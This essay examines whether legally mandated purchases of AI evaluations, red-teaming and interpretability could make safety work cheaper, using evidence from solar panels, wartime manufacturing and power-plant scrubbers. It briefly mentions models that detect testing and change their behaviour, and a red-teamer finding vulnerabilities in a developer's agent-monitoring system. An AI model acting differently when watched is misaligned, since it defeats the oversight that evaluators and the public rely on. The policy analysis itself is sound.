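# Could Mandated Demand Create Learning Curves for AI Safety Techniques?

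## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) test their models for dangerous abilities and hidden faults, and they hire outside specialists for some of this work. It is slow and requires scarce skills, and developers still largely choose how much of it to buy. Solar panels were also once expensive and rare. Governments subsidised buyers, manufacturers learned to cut costs as they produced more, and people eventually bought panels because they were cheap. Some people in AI policy hope to do the same for safety work. A law, a procurement rule or a subsidy would create buyers, suppliers would gain experience, and costs would fall until thorough testing became routine even for developers not legally required to do it.

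Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the AI research nonprofit Transluce, compares AI oversight to solar power in *Building technology to drive AI governance*. Steinhardt argues that cutting emissions meant fighting economic incentives until wind and solar became cheap, after which the incentives favored cutting emissions and the market paid for further research. AI oversight has not reached that point. Steinhardt gives the example of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models and "often spends person-months of work on a single evaluation suite". METR has to recruit people to attempt the same tasks as the model, run many trials, and read through the results by hand to learn why the model succeeded or failed. If such work became cheap, Steinhardt expects that developers' curiosity, customers' demands and the fear of lawsuits would provide most of the remaining incentive to do it.

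Steinhardt offers one piece of evidence from AI itself, drawn from Transluce's tool Docent. Docent reads the records left by AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks using software tools) and, according to Transluce's *Welcome to Docent*, identifies which failures drove the result of a test. This saves a lot of reading, because a single record can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), as Steinhardt noted in Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*. Steinhardt reports that working through many users' problems has lowered costs and raised quality in a way that "matches the Wright's law pattern", Wright's law being another name for the learning curve. This is a supplier's impression of its own product, and Steinhardt gives no unit costs or volumes from which to calculate a learning rate.

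Steinhardt also addresses engineers more than legislators, advising them to build cheap tools so that good governance becomes feasible. Mandated demand reverses this order, with the law first and the cheap tools after. Steinhardt's food-safety example only partly fits the reversed order. In it, subsidised milk depots proved the market for pasteurised milk, and commercial investment then lowered its cost. Mandatory standards are credited with reducing typhoid rather than with lowering the cost.

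The legal version of the idea comes from *Regulatory Markets* (2026), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of the AI developer Anthropic. Hadfield and Clark propose that governments set the outcomes they want, license private regulators to achieve them, and require AI companies to buy those regulators' services. They expect competition for these customers to draw investment into new regulatory technology, which they think the public sector is unlikely to build. Red-teaming is one of their main examples. They do not predict that costs will fall at any particular rate.

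### What the buyer gets

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The buyer pays for test tasks, computing time and specialists, and receives scores with an interpretation of them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, mostly reports average pass rates, meaning the share of attempts in which the model solved the task. Its tests also generate thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long, and the institute analysed almost 6,400 of them from recent exercises to find patterns that the averages hide. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluators send requests to a model through an external interface. A more intrusive service appeared in 2026, in which evaluators work inside the developer's offices with access to staff, documents and internal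 systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) judges that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, because a model may be capable of worse behaviour than testers have found.

Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt to make an AI system misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. The buyer pays for human or automated attackers and receives a list of attacks that worked. Charnock and colleagues report that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Open competitions work on a much larger scale, and one produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 commercial AI systems. When the list is short, the buyer often cannot tell whether the system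 is robust or the red team was weak.

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings to explain or predict its behaviour. A legislator could order companies to buy evaluations, but it is much less clear what an order to buy interpretability would require. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's output as "insights": findings about how a model represents or processes information, explanations of its mechanisms, or methods that clarify its behaviour. A developer might use an insight to remove an unwanted behaviour without retraining the whole model, and Anthropic has examined a model's internal activity as part of a safety audit. But most methods need direct access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), which leading developers keep secret, and users need specialised knowledge. In one benchmark the paper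 cites, simpler methods such as prompting and further training often steered models better than interpretability methods did.

### The arithmetic of a learning curve

A learning curve describes how unit cost falls with experience, where experience means the total number of units that suppliers have ever produced. The usual formula is

C(x) = C(1) · x^(−b)

Here x is cumulative production, C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(x) is the cost of unit number x, and b is a positive number that sets how steep the curve is. Suppose production to date doubles from x to 2x. The new cost divided by the old is 2^(−b), and x has dropped out of the expression, so every doubling cuts cost by the same percentage whether it takes an industry from 1 unit to 2 or from 1 million to 2 million. That percentage is the learning rate:

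learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

Max Roser's *Learning curves*, published by Our World in Data, gives an average learning rate of about 20% for solar panels across published studies, which corresponds to a b of about 0.32. Each doubling leaves 80% of the previous cost, so ten doublings leave 0.8^10, or about 0.107, a fall of about 89%. At that rate, if the first evaluation suite of some kind cost $1 million, the 1,024th would cost around $107,000. With a learning rate of 10%, ten doublings would cut the cost by 65%, and with a rate of 5%, by only 40%.

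Ten doublings also multiply total production roughly a thousandfold. If an industry has completed 100 evaluations and a mandate adds 100 more every year, the total doubles after one year, but the next doublings arrive only after three, seven and fifteen years. At a 20% learning rate, the cost would be down by 20% after the first year, 36% after the third, 49% after the seventh and 59% after the fifteenth. A fixed legal quota therefore produces most of its cost reduction early. For costs to keep falling at a steady pace, purchases have to keep growing. Solar purchases did keep growing, because each fall in price opened up new uses.

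The formula summarizes what happened in some industries and may not hold in a new one. Roser notes that most technologies do not follow it. Bicycles, fridges and coal power plants, for example, have not become exponentially cheaper as the world produced more of them. The direction of causation is also unclear, because demand may lower prices but low prices also stimulate demand.

### Pulling and pushing

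Economists use the term "demand pull" for policies that speed up innovation by enlarging the market for a product. *Breaking the ICE* (Luetkehaus et al., 2024) gives purchase grants for consumers as an example. Procurement rules and audit mandates belong in the same category, including a rule that every frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) must undergo an outside audit. "Technology push" policies pay for research and development directly or make it cheaper, as a government grant to an interpretability laboratory would. The two can reinforce each other, because customers influence which research gets done and new inventions create new wants. *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change* (2021) traces this interdependence through patents and the links between industries.

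Induced innovation is the related idea that inventors work on what prices or rules make profitable. The economist John Hicks proposed it in *The Theory of Wages* (1932), arguing that when one input to production becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. If a law obliged developers to buy tests that take months of expert labour, there would be ready demand for tools that save that labour. Learning by doing requires actual production, but induced innovation requires only the expectation of sales, so a credible law could attract investment in testing tools before anyone had bought an extra test. Hadfield and Clark's proposal relies mainly on induced innovation, while Steinhardt's report about Docent relies mainly on learning by doing.

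Demand pull can fail to produce the most important inventions. In *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change*, Nemet (2009) found that filings of the most highly cited wind power patents fell steeply just as government-backed demand was creating a multibillion-dollar market. If AI safety resembles wind power in this respect, a mandate would do more for evaluations, where much of the expense is labour that better software might save, than for interpretability, where researchers are still working out which methods are useful.

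### Why developers may buy too little safety

The case for government action depends on developers buying less testing than is worth having. There are three standard reasons to suspect that they do. The simplest is that much of the harm falls on other people. When someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, the victim suffers and the developer records no expense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a developer who delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

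Customers cannot easily see what they are getting. In 1970, George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how this undermines a market. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars have little reason to sell. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the argument to AI companies, which earn too little from governing their systems well if outsiders cannot distinguish them from companies that only claim to. The market for testing has the same problem, because a rigorous evaluation and a superficial one can both produce a reassuring report.

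Safety research also has large upfront costs, and a good part of the benefit goes to competitors, who can copy a published method without having paid to develop it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists this among the distortions in the frontier AI industry, alongside the race for market share. It finds far less evidence of distortion where accidents are frequent and minor. That seems right, because the owner of a chatbot that insults customers every day will pay to fix it. It also fits Steinhardt's description of the market for testing tools, where most customers ask about toxicity, factual errors and legal compliance, and demand for tests of deception or long-run agent behaviour is only beginning to emerge.

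*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) formalizes part of this. It models one provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer-service chatbot. The chatbot lowers the agencies' costs but occasionally causes an accident, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, and the agencies suffer the loss. The provider and the agencies can both make accidents rarer by paying for more safety training data, for example from red-teaming. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety. Each agency then bargains with the provider over the access fee, decides how much safety training to add, and chooses how much to sell.

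The agencies turn out to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. A safer chatbot means lower costs, and lower costs let an agency take business from its rivals. The provider, by contrast, may spend too little. Its safety training helps every agency at once, but bargaining leaves it with only part of the gain. The size of the shortfall follows from Tsoy's equations. Under a flat subscription fee, and as long as the agencies keep adding safety training of their own, the provider's investment as a share of the level best for the industry is

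φ^(1/(1−ρ))

where φ is the provider's bargaining power, between 0 and 1, and ρ measures how well its general safety data carries over to the agencies' particular tasks. If both are one half, the provider invests a quarter of what would suit the industry. The chatbots end up no less safe in this case, because the agencies make up the difference. They do it separately, though, each paying for work that the provider could have done once for all of them.

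A required minimum for the provider's safety investment raises that investment and never lowers total safety. A moderate minimum also raises the industry's profit in the case just described, but one set too high can drive the provider out of the market. Fines raise safety but lower profits, while subsidies raise both at the taxpayer's expense. Tsoy acknowledges that the model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks, and that it assumes perfect enforcement, including audits that work. The model also holds the price of a unit of safety training constant however much anyone buys. It therefore supports the view that a mandate can raise safety spending above the market level, but gives no reason to think that the spending would make safety cheaper.

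Actual incidents also suggest that demand is weak, but they raise doubts about how much falling costs would help. Casper and colleagues write that researchers had predicted some prominent AI incidents of the past year and had known for years how to mitigate them, but that market incentives alone did not prevent them. If the remedies already existed and developers did not use them, price may not have been the main obstacle. Cheaper tools do less for a developer who gains nothing from testing than for one who wants to test but finds it too expensive.

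### What has to hold

A mandate could start a learning curve only if it led to enough purchases. There are few frontier developers, so a rule that covers only them may generate a few dozen large jobs a year, whereas the solar industry had millions of panels. A wider rule that covered the many businesses building products on frontier models would lead to more sales, but the tests sold would be simpler, and experience with simple tests may not make the hard ones cheaper.

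The product also has to be repeatable. A watt of solar capacity is the same now as it was in the 1970s, but a test that was demanding for last year's model may be trivial for this year's, and some models can now detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. The cost of running the same test to the same standard may therefore fall steeply while the cost of testing the newest models adequately rises. Good oversight would become routine only if the cost of adequate testing fell.

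The knowledge from one job also has to carry over to the next, and preferably from one supplier to another. Spillovers to rivals discourage a company from investing in safety methods, but without them, each company has its own short learning curve and the industry has no shared one. An evaluator who spends three weeks studying a developer's monitoring system learns a lot about it, but much of that knowledge is confidential and some of it is useless anywhere else.

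Finally, the buyer has to reward quality. Someone who buys a solar panel wants electricity and will notice if the panel produces none. A company that buys an audit because the law requires one may want only the certificate, in which case suppliers will learn to produce certificates cheaply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that an audit is valuable as a signal because it is costly to fake. Suppliers can cut the price of an audit by automating the reading of transcripts, which preserves that value, or by asking fewer difficult questions, which reduces it. Both would look the same on a chart of cost against cumulative sales.

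## When more demand makes a product cheaper

Costs can fall as cumulative sales rise even in an industry where nobody learns anything from production. Costs often fall for reasons outside the industry, such as cheaper materials or a discovery made elsewhere, and lower prices increase sales. A chart of cost against cumulative sales then slopes downwards, just as it would if manufacturers had learned to cut costs by producing more. A government that relied on this chart and paid for extra production would not reduce costs by doing so.

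### Nordhaus's critique

The economist William Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, raised this objection against climate and energy models that rely on learning curves. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, restate the argument with an equation for cost and another for demand:

c = c₀ · Z^(−b) · e^(−at)

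Q = D₀ · c^(−ε) · e^(dt)

Here c is unit cost in year t, and c₀ and D₀ are constants. Z is cumulative production, and b is the learning exponent from the usual formula. The new term, a, is the rate at which cost would fall each year if experience stood still. In the demand equation, Q is the quantity sold, ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%, and d is the rate at which demand would grow at a constant price. Suppose that price equals unit cost and that production grows at a steady rate, so that cumulative production grows at the same rate. A researcher who plots the logarithm of cost against the logarithm of cumulative production will then measure a slope of

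−(a + bd) / (aε + d)

The slope equals −b, the true effect of experience, only when a is zero. Suppose an industry has no learning, so b is zero. If outside progress cuts costs by 4% a year, demand grows by 8% a year on its own, and each 1% fall in price raises sales by 1%, the slope is −0.04/0.12, or −1/3. A researcher would then report a learning rate of 21%, about the figure usually given for solar panels, even though a mandate that doubled production in this industry would not lower the cost.

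Adding the passage of time to a regression as a second explanation seldom shows how much of a fall in cost came from experience. Production in a growing industry tends to rise by a similar percentage every year, and adding up past years smooths out the fluctuations, so the logarithm of cumulative production rises in almost a straight line over time. A regression cannot reliably separate two explanations that move together. Lafond and colleagues cite research on renewable energy in which the estimated effect of experience shrank sharply once a time trend was added. Separating the effects of experience and time requires data from an industry whose output rose and fell for reasons that had little to do with cost.

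### Evidence from wartime production

Demand for American arms in the Second World War came close to being independent of price. The army and navy ordered what the fighting required, and a review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Price was among the twelve criteria for placing contracts in 1940. By March 1942 there were only three, which concerned speed of delivery and the use of available factories and machinery. Orders also surged, levelled off and then fell, so experience did not grow steadily over time. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped steeply by the following spring, but the hours of labour per car kept falling.

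Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of records. The most detailed contains 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit, mostly for aircraft, with some for ships and Ford vehicles. After allowing for a time trend, they found that labour hours fell by about 14% with each doubling of experience, and that the time trend accounted for a third of the total decline. A broader set gives early and late unit costs for 523 products from every category of war materiel. Those costs fell by only about 4% with each doubling, and the time trend accounted for 60% of the decline. In the third set, which contains price indices for War Department contracts, the corresponding figures were about 7% and 54%. Overall, they conclude that experience and the passage of time mattered about equally.

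This supports the case for mandated demand, because extra orders did lower costs, but by much less than an ordinary learning curve would suggest. Aircraft manufacturing was improving unusually fast, which helps explain the gap between 14% and 4%. Labour hours are also only part of cost, so a factory that replaces workers with machinery improves more on labour hours than on total cost.

Price changes also varied widely around the average. Prices rose at the Quartermaster Corps, which bought clothing and other common goods that industry had produced in quantity long before the war. The result for contract prices is also fragile, because the estimated effect of experience disappeared when Lafond and colleagues let each branch of the department have its own time trend, though the margin of error was wide. They advise governments to check whether a product has a record of getting cheaper with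 experience before stimulating demand for it.

The comparison between wartime factories and AI testing has two limits. First, the factories mostly built fixed designs, whereas test designers have to keep up with new models. Boeing's Seattle plant, for example, made 6,981 B-17 bombers and changed the design little after the first 134. Second, "experience" in these estimates stands for everything that grew along with production of a particular item, including any research that the orders paid for, so it does not necessarily mean that workers became more skilled. A government deciding whether to create demand can tolerate this ambiguity, because the orders lowered the cost either way, but it matters more when choosing between a purchase mandate and a research grant.

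### Learning under pressure

Even in wartime, officials preferred to send orders to factories they expected to deliver. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) found that the American aircraft production lines with the most accumulated output had already been more productive the year before. The classic aircraft learning curves therefore partly reflect the government's skill at choosing good plants.

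Ilzetzki gets around this by using the fact that military strategy determined whether the country needed more bombers or more fighters, regardless of how productive any one plant was. For each of 204 combinations of plant and model, Ilzetzki predicted demand from the output of all the other production lines making the same broad type of aircraft. When the air forces wanted bombers, orders for bombers rose across the country, at less productive plants as well as more productive ones. An extra 1% of predicted demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent within a year. This measure of productivity accounts for capital as well as labour, so the gain did not come simply from giving each worker more factory space.

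The gains were much larger in plants that were already using their buildings and machines intensively. Output per hour rose 60% more there than in plants with spare capacity, and productivity counting capital as well as labour rose twice as much. These plants subcontracted work, tried to reduce absenteeism, and replaced craft methods with production lines. Before the war, manufacturers had built aircraft almost by hand to each customer's specifications, because orders were too small and erratic to justify anything else. The Army Air Forces also had to agree to buy standard models, which it then altered in separate modification centres.

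If audits of AI systems work the same way, a mandate that only keeps existing auditors busy may teach them little. A mandate that brings more work than their current methods can handle gives them a reason to reorganise. But overstretched auditors can also cope by looking less closely, and this may be harder to detect than a shortfall in aircraft or a drop in their quality, because the air forces could count and test the planes.

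The evidence is less clear on how long such gains last. Ilzetzki found that, after allowing for current production, the effect of accumulated experience faded quickly, which could mean that plants forget much of what they learn. Lafond and colleagues found nearly the opposite: current production had little additional effect once they had allowed for experience and time. The effects of past and present output are hard to separate in these records, and neither study settles which matters more. A temporary mandate could leave behind a lasting saving if accumulated experience lowers costs, but some of the saving could disappear when the mandate expires if it came from the pressure of current orders.

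### What made solar panels cheap

Solar power is the favourite precedent for creating demand by policy, and researchers have taken its costs apart in unusual detail. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, put the cost of a solar panel at $29.07 per watt in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, all in 2015 dollars. As Nordhaus's critique implies, the familiar learning rate of about 20% cannot reveal what caused the fall, so Kavlak and colleagues started from engineering. In simplified form, their equation is

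cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) / (watts per panel × share of output without faults)

Each item depends on things engineers can measure. The cost of silicon per panel, for example, depends on the price of silicon, the thickness of the wafers (the thin slices from which manufacturers make solar cells) and the amount lost in cutting them. Factory costs per panel fall by about 17% each time a plant's size doubles. Several factors changed at once and their effects multiply, so if an analyst changed them one at a time, each factor's share would depend on the order. Kavlak and colleagues avoid this problem by, in effect, dividing the period into tiny steps and adding up each factor's contribution across them. The table gives their results as percentages of the total fall in cost. A negative number means the factor pushed costs up.

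| Source of the fall | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient panels | 24 | 12 | 23 |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22 | 14 | 21 |
| Lower silicon price | 18 | 3 | 16 |
| Less silicon per panel | 15 | 8 | 14 |
| Larger wafers | 11 | 16 | 11 |
| Larger factories | 8 | 36 | 11 |
| Fewer faulty units | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Other changes in factory costs | −5 | 4 | −4 |

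Kavlak and colleagues then classified the improvements by the kind of activity that produced them. They counted an improvement as research and development if it needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, and as learning by doing if it came in small steps from routine manufacturing. Public and private research produced 59% of the fall, and economies of scale produced 22%. Learning by doing, the popular explanation, produced only 7%, nearly all of it from making fewer faulty panels.

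The evidence that demand lowered costs is stronger than the evidence that practice did. A larger market makes it worthwhile to build bigger factories and pay for private research, so Kavlak and colleagues credit policies that stimulated the market with about 60% of the fall in costs. This figure combines the contributions of scale, learning by doing and half of the research. They count half because companies and governments have spent similar amounts on research. If private research had achieved nothing, the share would still be about a third. However, neither figure comes from a comparison with a world without subsidies. The method attributes all the growth in factories and all private research to policy, although some of both would presumably have happened anyway.

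The long-run column also mostly reflects the early years rather than the subsidy boom, because its shares are measured in dollars and $25 of the $28 fall came before 2001. The percentage decline was slightly faster after 2001, at about 11% a year compared with 9%, and the mix of causes changed. Typical factories grew from 13 megawatts of annual output to 1,000, and plant size became the largest single cause. The years after 2001 are the better guide to what a big, sustained market can do, and the market in those years mainly increased the scale of production.

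Nemet's earlier breakdown, published in 2006, also found that learning by doing had a limited effect. But it attributed 46% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2001 to larger plants, where Kavlak and colleagues attribute 8%. Much of the difference comes from a modelling choice. Nemet assumed that every cost depends on plant size, while Kavlak and colleagues exempted the cost of materials. Since the estimates can vary this much, their exact percentages deserve little weight. The limited effect of learning by doing is more secure, because both studies found it.

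The evidence that demand leads to invention is less favourable. *Directed Technical Change and Renewable Energies* (2026) reports that energy prices, research support and direct public investment are all associated with more solar innovation, but finds no effect from support to consumers. This need not contradict the cost figures, because a subsidy can lead manufacturers to build larger factories without inventing anything. In *Demanding Innovation*, Gerarden (2018) separates two effects of a consumer subsidy. It increases sales at existing production costs, and it may also encourage manufacturers to innovate, which lowers their later costs. A mandate that had only the first effect would increase the amount of testing, which might be worthwhile in itself, but would not start a learning curve.

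Some of solar's progress did not depend on solar buyers. Until the mid-2000s, panel manufacturers used silicon wafers that the computer-chip industry had rejected, and they borrowed its methods of growing and slicing crystals. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that developments outside the solar industry accounted for at most 23% of the fall in panel costs. Similarly, AI evaluators can use cheaper computing and more capable AI models whether or not any law requires an evaluation.

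### Why some products learn and others do not

Nuclear power had strong government support too, but did not become cheap. In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020), Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt reviewed published learning rates for low-carbon technologies and sorted the technologies by how complex their designs are and how much they need to be customised.

A design is complex, in their sense, if it has many parts that affect one another in ways engineers find hard to predict. In an interview with David Roberts, *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt suggested a simple test of whether replacing one component would force changes to many others. A larger battery of the same voltage will work in a phone, but a wind turbine with longer blades may fall apart unless engineers redesign the rest of it. Solar panels are at the simple end of this axis, cars and wind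 turbines in the middle, and nuclear plants at the complex end.

The need for customisation is how much suppliers have to adapt the product to each site or user. A solar panel in India looks much like one in Switzerland. A rooftop installation has to be adapted somewhat to the roof, and the insulation of an old building depends on its construction, the climate and the owner's wishes. The customisation of a power plant that burns plant matter is less visible, but its design depends on what it will burn.

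Malhotra and Schmidt expect learning to be fastest for products that are both simple and standard, and solar panels are their model case. But a simple design is not enough. Schmidt pointed out that a stone axe is simple but takes only a handful of steps to make, which leaves little to improve. A solar panel takes hundreds of steps to make, and most of the innovation happened in those steps. Manufacturers could try a change on the production line, see the result, and apply what they learned to everything they made afterwards.

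Nuclear plants are at the opposite corner. A builder who finds an improvement may have to wait years to use it in the next plant, and the change may interact badly with another part of the plant. One country builds one or two plants, another builds one or two of a different kind, and they share little of what they learn. Malhotra cited a similar problem with carbon capture plants, which remove carbon dioxide from exhaust gases. Builders of later plants had learned little from the demonstration projects.

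Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, tested whether technologies sold in small units have higher learning rates than those sold in large ones. They calculated learning rates in two ways, because capacity can double through more units or bigger ones. Smaller units were associated with higher learning rates on both measures, but unit size explained only about a third of the variation. Nuclear power and flue-gas desulphurisation, a pollution control for power stations, were outliers with negative learning rates, meaning that their costs rose with experience. Both spread anyway, with strong political support. Wilson and colleagues also examined 350 electricity projects and found that cost overruns tended to grow with project size for nuclear, hydroelectric and thermal plants, but to shrink for wind and solar, where a large project consists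 of many copies of a small unit.

The evidence for this scheme is only suggestive. Malhotra described it as a heuristic, and an analyst who already knows that solar panels became cheap may be inclined to call them simple. *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* calls for more systematic ways to measure both axes. Still, the scheme gives a reason why identical subsidies could have very different effects, which the learning-curve formula does not.

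Products can also move along the axes. Early wind turbines came in many local designs. Manufacturers later settled on standard platforms and limited local variation to features such as blade coatings for cold or desert sites. The wartime air forces did much the same when they bought standard aircraft and altered them elsewhere. Schmidt suggested that governments could attach a standardisation process to a subsidy, but thought that reducing complexity would be much harder. For products that remain complex and customised, Malhotra and Schmidt recommend that countries coordinate research, demonstration projects, purchases and regulation, so that each supplier can learn from more than a few domestic projects.

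### The part of solar that stayed expensive

The cost of solar power includes the panels and the work of designing the system, obtaining permits and installing it. Researchers call the money spent on this work "soft costs" and the working practices behind it "soft technology". Klemun's *Effects of hardware and soft features on the performance evolution* gives wages and the time a task takes as examples of soft features, and notes that these can vary by place even when the product leaving the factory is identical.

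The cost of installing a solar system has fallen by more than 99% since 1980, according to MIT News' *To improve solar and other clean energy tech, look beyond hardware*, but improvements in soft technology, such as permitting processes, account for only 10% to 15% of that fall. Soft costs now typically make up 35% to 64% of the total. They are about half as high in Germany as in the United States, and countries that did this work efficiently twenty years ago generally still do it better than the rest. The underlying study, *Mechanisms of hardware and soft technology evolution* (Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues, 2023), concludes that soft technology improved more slowly than hardware and spread less readily from place to place. Unlike a better panel, which reaches every country through trade, a faster permit office helps only its own applicants.

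The part of a product's cost that falls slowly can soon make up most of the total. Suppose half of the cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production and the other half does not fall at all. Five doublings cut the first half by two thirds but the total by only about a third, and the part that does not fall then makes up three quarters of what is left. Ten doublings cut the total by 45%. The total can never fall below half of the original cost, however much the industry produces.

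Better hardware did lower some soft costs. Panel efficiency doubled between 1980 and 2017, which cut the cost of the whole system by 17%, and about 40% of that saving came from lower soft costs. An installer who needs half as many panels for the same power has less to carry and bolt down. Klemun and colleagues' work therefore suggests reducing soft costs either by redesigning the equipment to need less labour or by improving the labour directly, for example by automating permits. Jessika Trancik, an author of the study, told MIT News that a society may not want to reduce some soft costs, such as wages.

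Regulation can add costs, which is a problem for anyone who hopes it will create a learning curve. Permits exist because of rules, and differing rules are one likely reason why soft costs differ between countries. A mandate to test AI systems would also add paperwork, and if every jurisdiction required a different report, the cost of that paperwork could grow with the market.

### What this predicts for AI safety work

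A standard automated test should get cheaper fastest. In such a test, software gives an AI model a fixed set of tasks and another program scores the results. It passes Schmidt's component check fairly well, since an evaluator can replace the model without changing most of the system. It also needs little adaptation to each developer. Like the giant solar factory, it offers economies of scale, because most of the expense lies in building the test. Even without any learning, if a suite cost $500,000 to build and $5,000 to run, ten runs would cost $55,000 each and a hundred runs $10,000 each.

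A mandate would cause only part of such a fall in cost. Computing would have become cheaper anyway, and the even split in the wartime data is at best a rough starting point for another industry. A test with very few steps might also be so cheap already that practice could not make it much cheaper. The best candidates for savings through practice are tests that are standard for the buyer but take the seller a lot of work, with tasks to write, long runs to supervise and transcripts to read.

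All of this concerns the like-for-like cost, the cost of the same test at different dates. The cost of adequate testing depends on how much of one test suite is still useful in the next. The software that runs the tasks and records the results can carry over, as can some of the skill of writing good tasks, but the tasks often cannot. The wartime records and solar figures cannot show how much can be reused in AI testing.

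A bespoke expert audit resembles a solar installation, or perhaps a retrofit of an old building. Auditors have to understand one developer's internal systems, interview its staff and decide which weaknesses matter, so most of the cost is skilled people's time. Judging by the energy evidence, costs would fall slowly, and the savings would tend to stay within one auditing firm or country. A larger market could still help by making it worthwhile to standardise part of the work. Developers could keep records in a common format and give auditors the same kinds of access, so that experts could spend their time on what is specific to each company. This would follow the example of the air forces' modification centres.

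AI might change this forecast by doing some of the auditors' work. The time experts spend reading transcripts is a soft cost, but software that reads them can spread as easily as a better solar panel. The remaining expert judgement would then make up a growing share of an audit's cost, as in the calculation above. Much of the saving would come from general progress in AI and would not depend on a mandate, although a mandate might lead auditors to adopt the software sooner.

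The case for learning through purchases is weakest for research-grade interpretability studies. They are complex, because researchers often cannot predict how a method that worked on one model will behave on another, and customised, because each study pursues its own questions about a particular model. There would be few buyers, and successive studies might have too little in common to count as units of one product. Lafond and colleagues cite Funk and Magee's finding that some technologies improved substantially before anyone produced them commercially, and research was also the largest source of solar's cost reductions. Both findings suggest paying for the research directly at this stage. The case for learning through purchases would become stronger once a method became a tool that outsiders could run on an unfamiliar model without its inventors' help, because buyers could then order the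 same product repeatedly.

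## Scrubbers: a safety technology that only the law made people buy

A sulphur scrubber removes sulphur dioxide, a gas that irritates the throat and causes acid rain, from the exhaust of a coal-fired power station. It raises the station's costs without giving it any more electricity to sell, and the benefit goes to the people and forests downwind. So a scrubber doesn't pay for itself however cheap it becomes, unlike a solar panel, whose owner can use or sell the electricity. *Experience curves for power plant emission control technologies* (Rubin, Yeh and colleagues, 2004) concludes that power companies have few if any private reasons to buy such equipment, so governments have to create the market.

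This makes scrubbers a closer precedent than solar panels for the AI tests that developers have least reason to buy, such as tests for rare, severe harms that would fall mostly on other people.

Power stations in London had scrubbers from 1926, and the American government began paying for research on sulphur control in 1955, so lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle to American adoption. Yet American power plants had only three commercial scrubbers in 1971, according to *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005). After three decades of regulation, about 30% of the country's coal-fired capacity had them.

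### The device and the rules

Burning coal turns the sulphur in it into sulphur dioxide. In the most common type of scrubber, the exhaust gas meets a mixture of limestone and water, and the sulphur dioxide reacts with the limestone to form gypsum, which the plant can sell or dump. Power plants later also had to control nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and acid rain. The most effective device injects ammonia into the exhaust, where a catalyst helps it convert the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water.

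Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited new coal plants to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of fuel energy, roughly 75% below the average at the time. A plant could meet this limit by burning low-sulphur coal. Congress amended the act in 1977, and the resulting 1979 standard required new plants to remove 70% to 90% of the sulphur dioxide, depending on the coal. Low-sulphur coal alone was no longer enough, so the rule in effect required a scrubber. According to *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2001), the purpose was to protect the jobs of miners in states with high-sulphur coal.

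The 1990 amendments abolished the percentage requirement and capped total emissions. From 1995, the dirtiest plants needed a tradable permit for each ton they emitted. They could install scrubbers, switch to lower-sulfur coal or buy permits from cleaner plants.

Both later rules produced less demand for scrubbers than people had expected. The 1979 standard covered only new and substantially modified plants, which gave power companies a reason to keep old ones running. A test mandate that covered only new AI models might similarly encourage developers to keep extending old ones. The 1990 law also covered existing plants, but it made scrubbers compete with other ways of cutting emissions (Bellas and Lange, 2004, *The Secondary Benefits of Market-Based Environmental Regulation*). Railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal cheap to transport, and by one estimate Popp cites, switching fuels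 achieved 55% of the reduction in 1995.

### How much cheaper the equipment became

The price of a scrubber depends on the size and age of the plant, the coal it burns and the limit it has to meet. Actual prices over time would therefore reflect both technical progress and changes in what buyers ordered. Rubin and colleagues avoided this problem by pricing the same job at different dates. They used cost studies by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, and the Electric Power Research Institute, the power companies' joint research body. Over two decades, they had repeatedly estimated the cost of a new scrubber for nearly the same imaginary plant, a 500-megawatt plant that burned coal with 3.5% sulphur and had to remove 90% of the sulphur dioxide.

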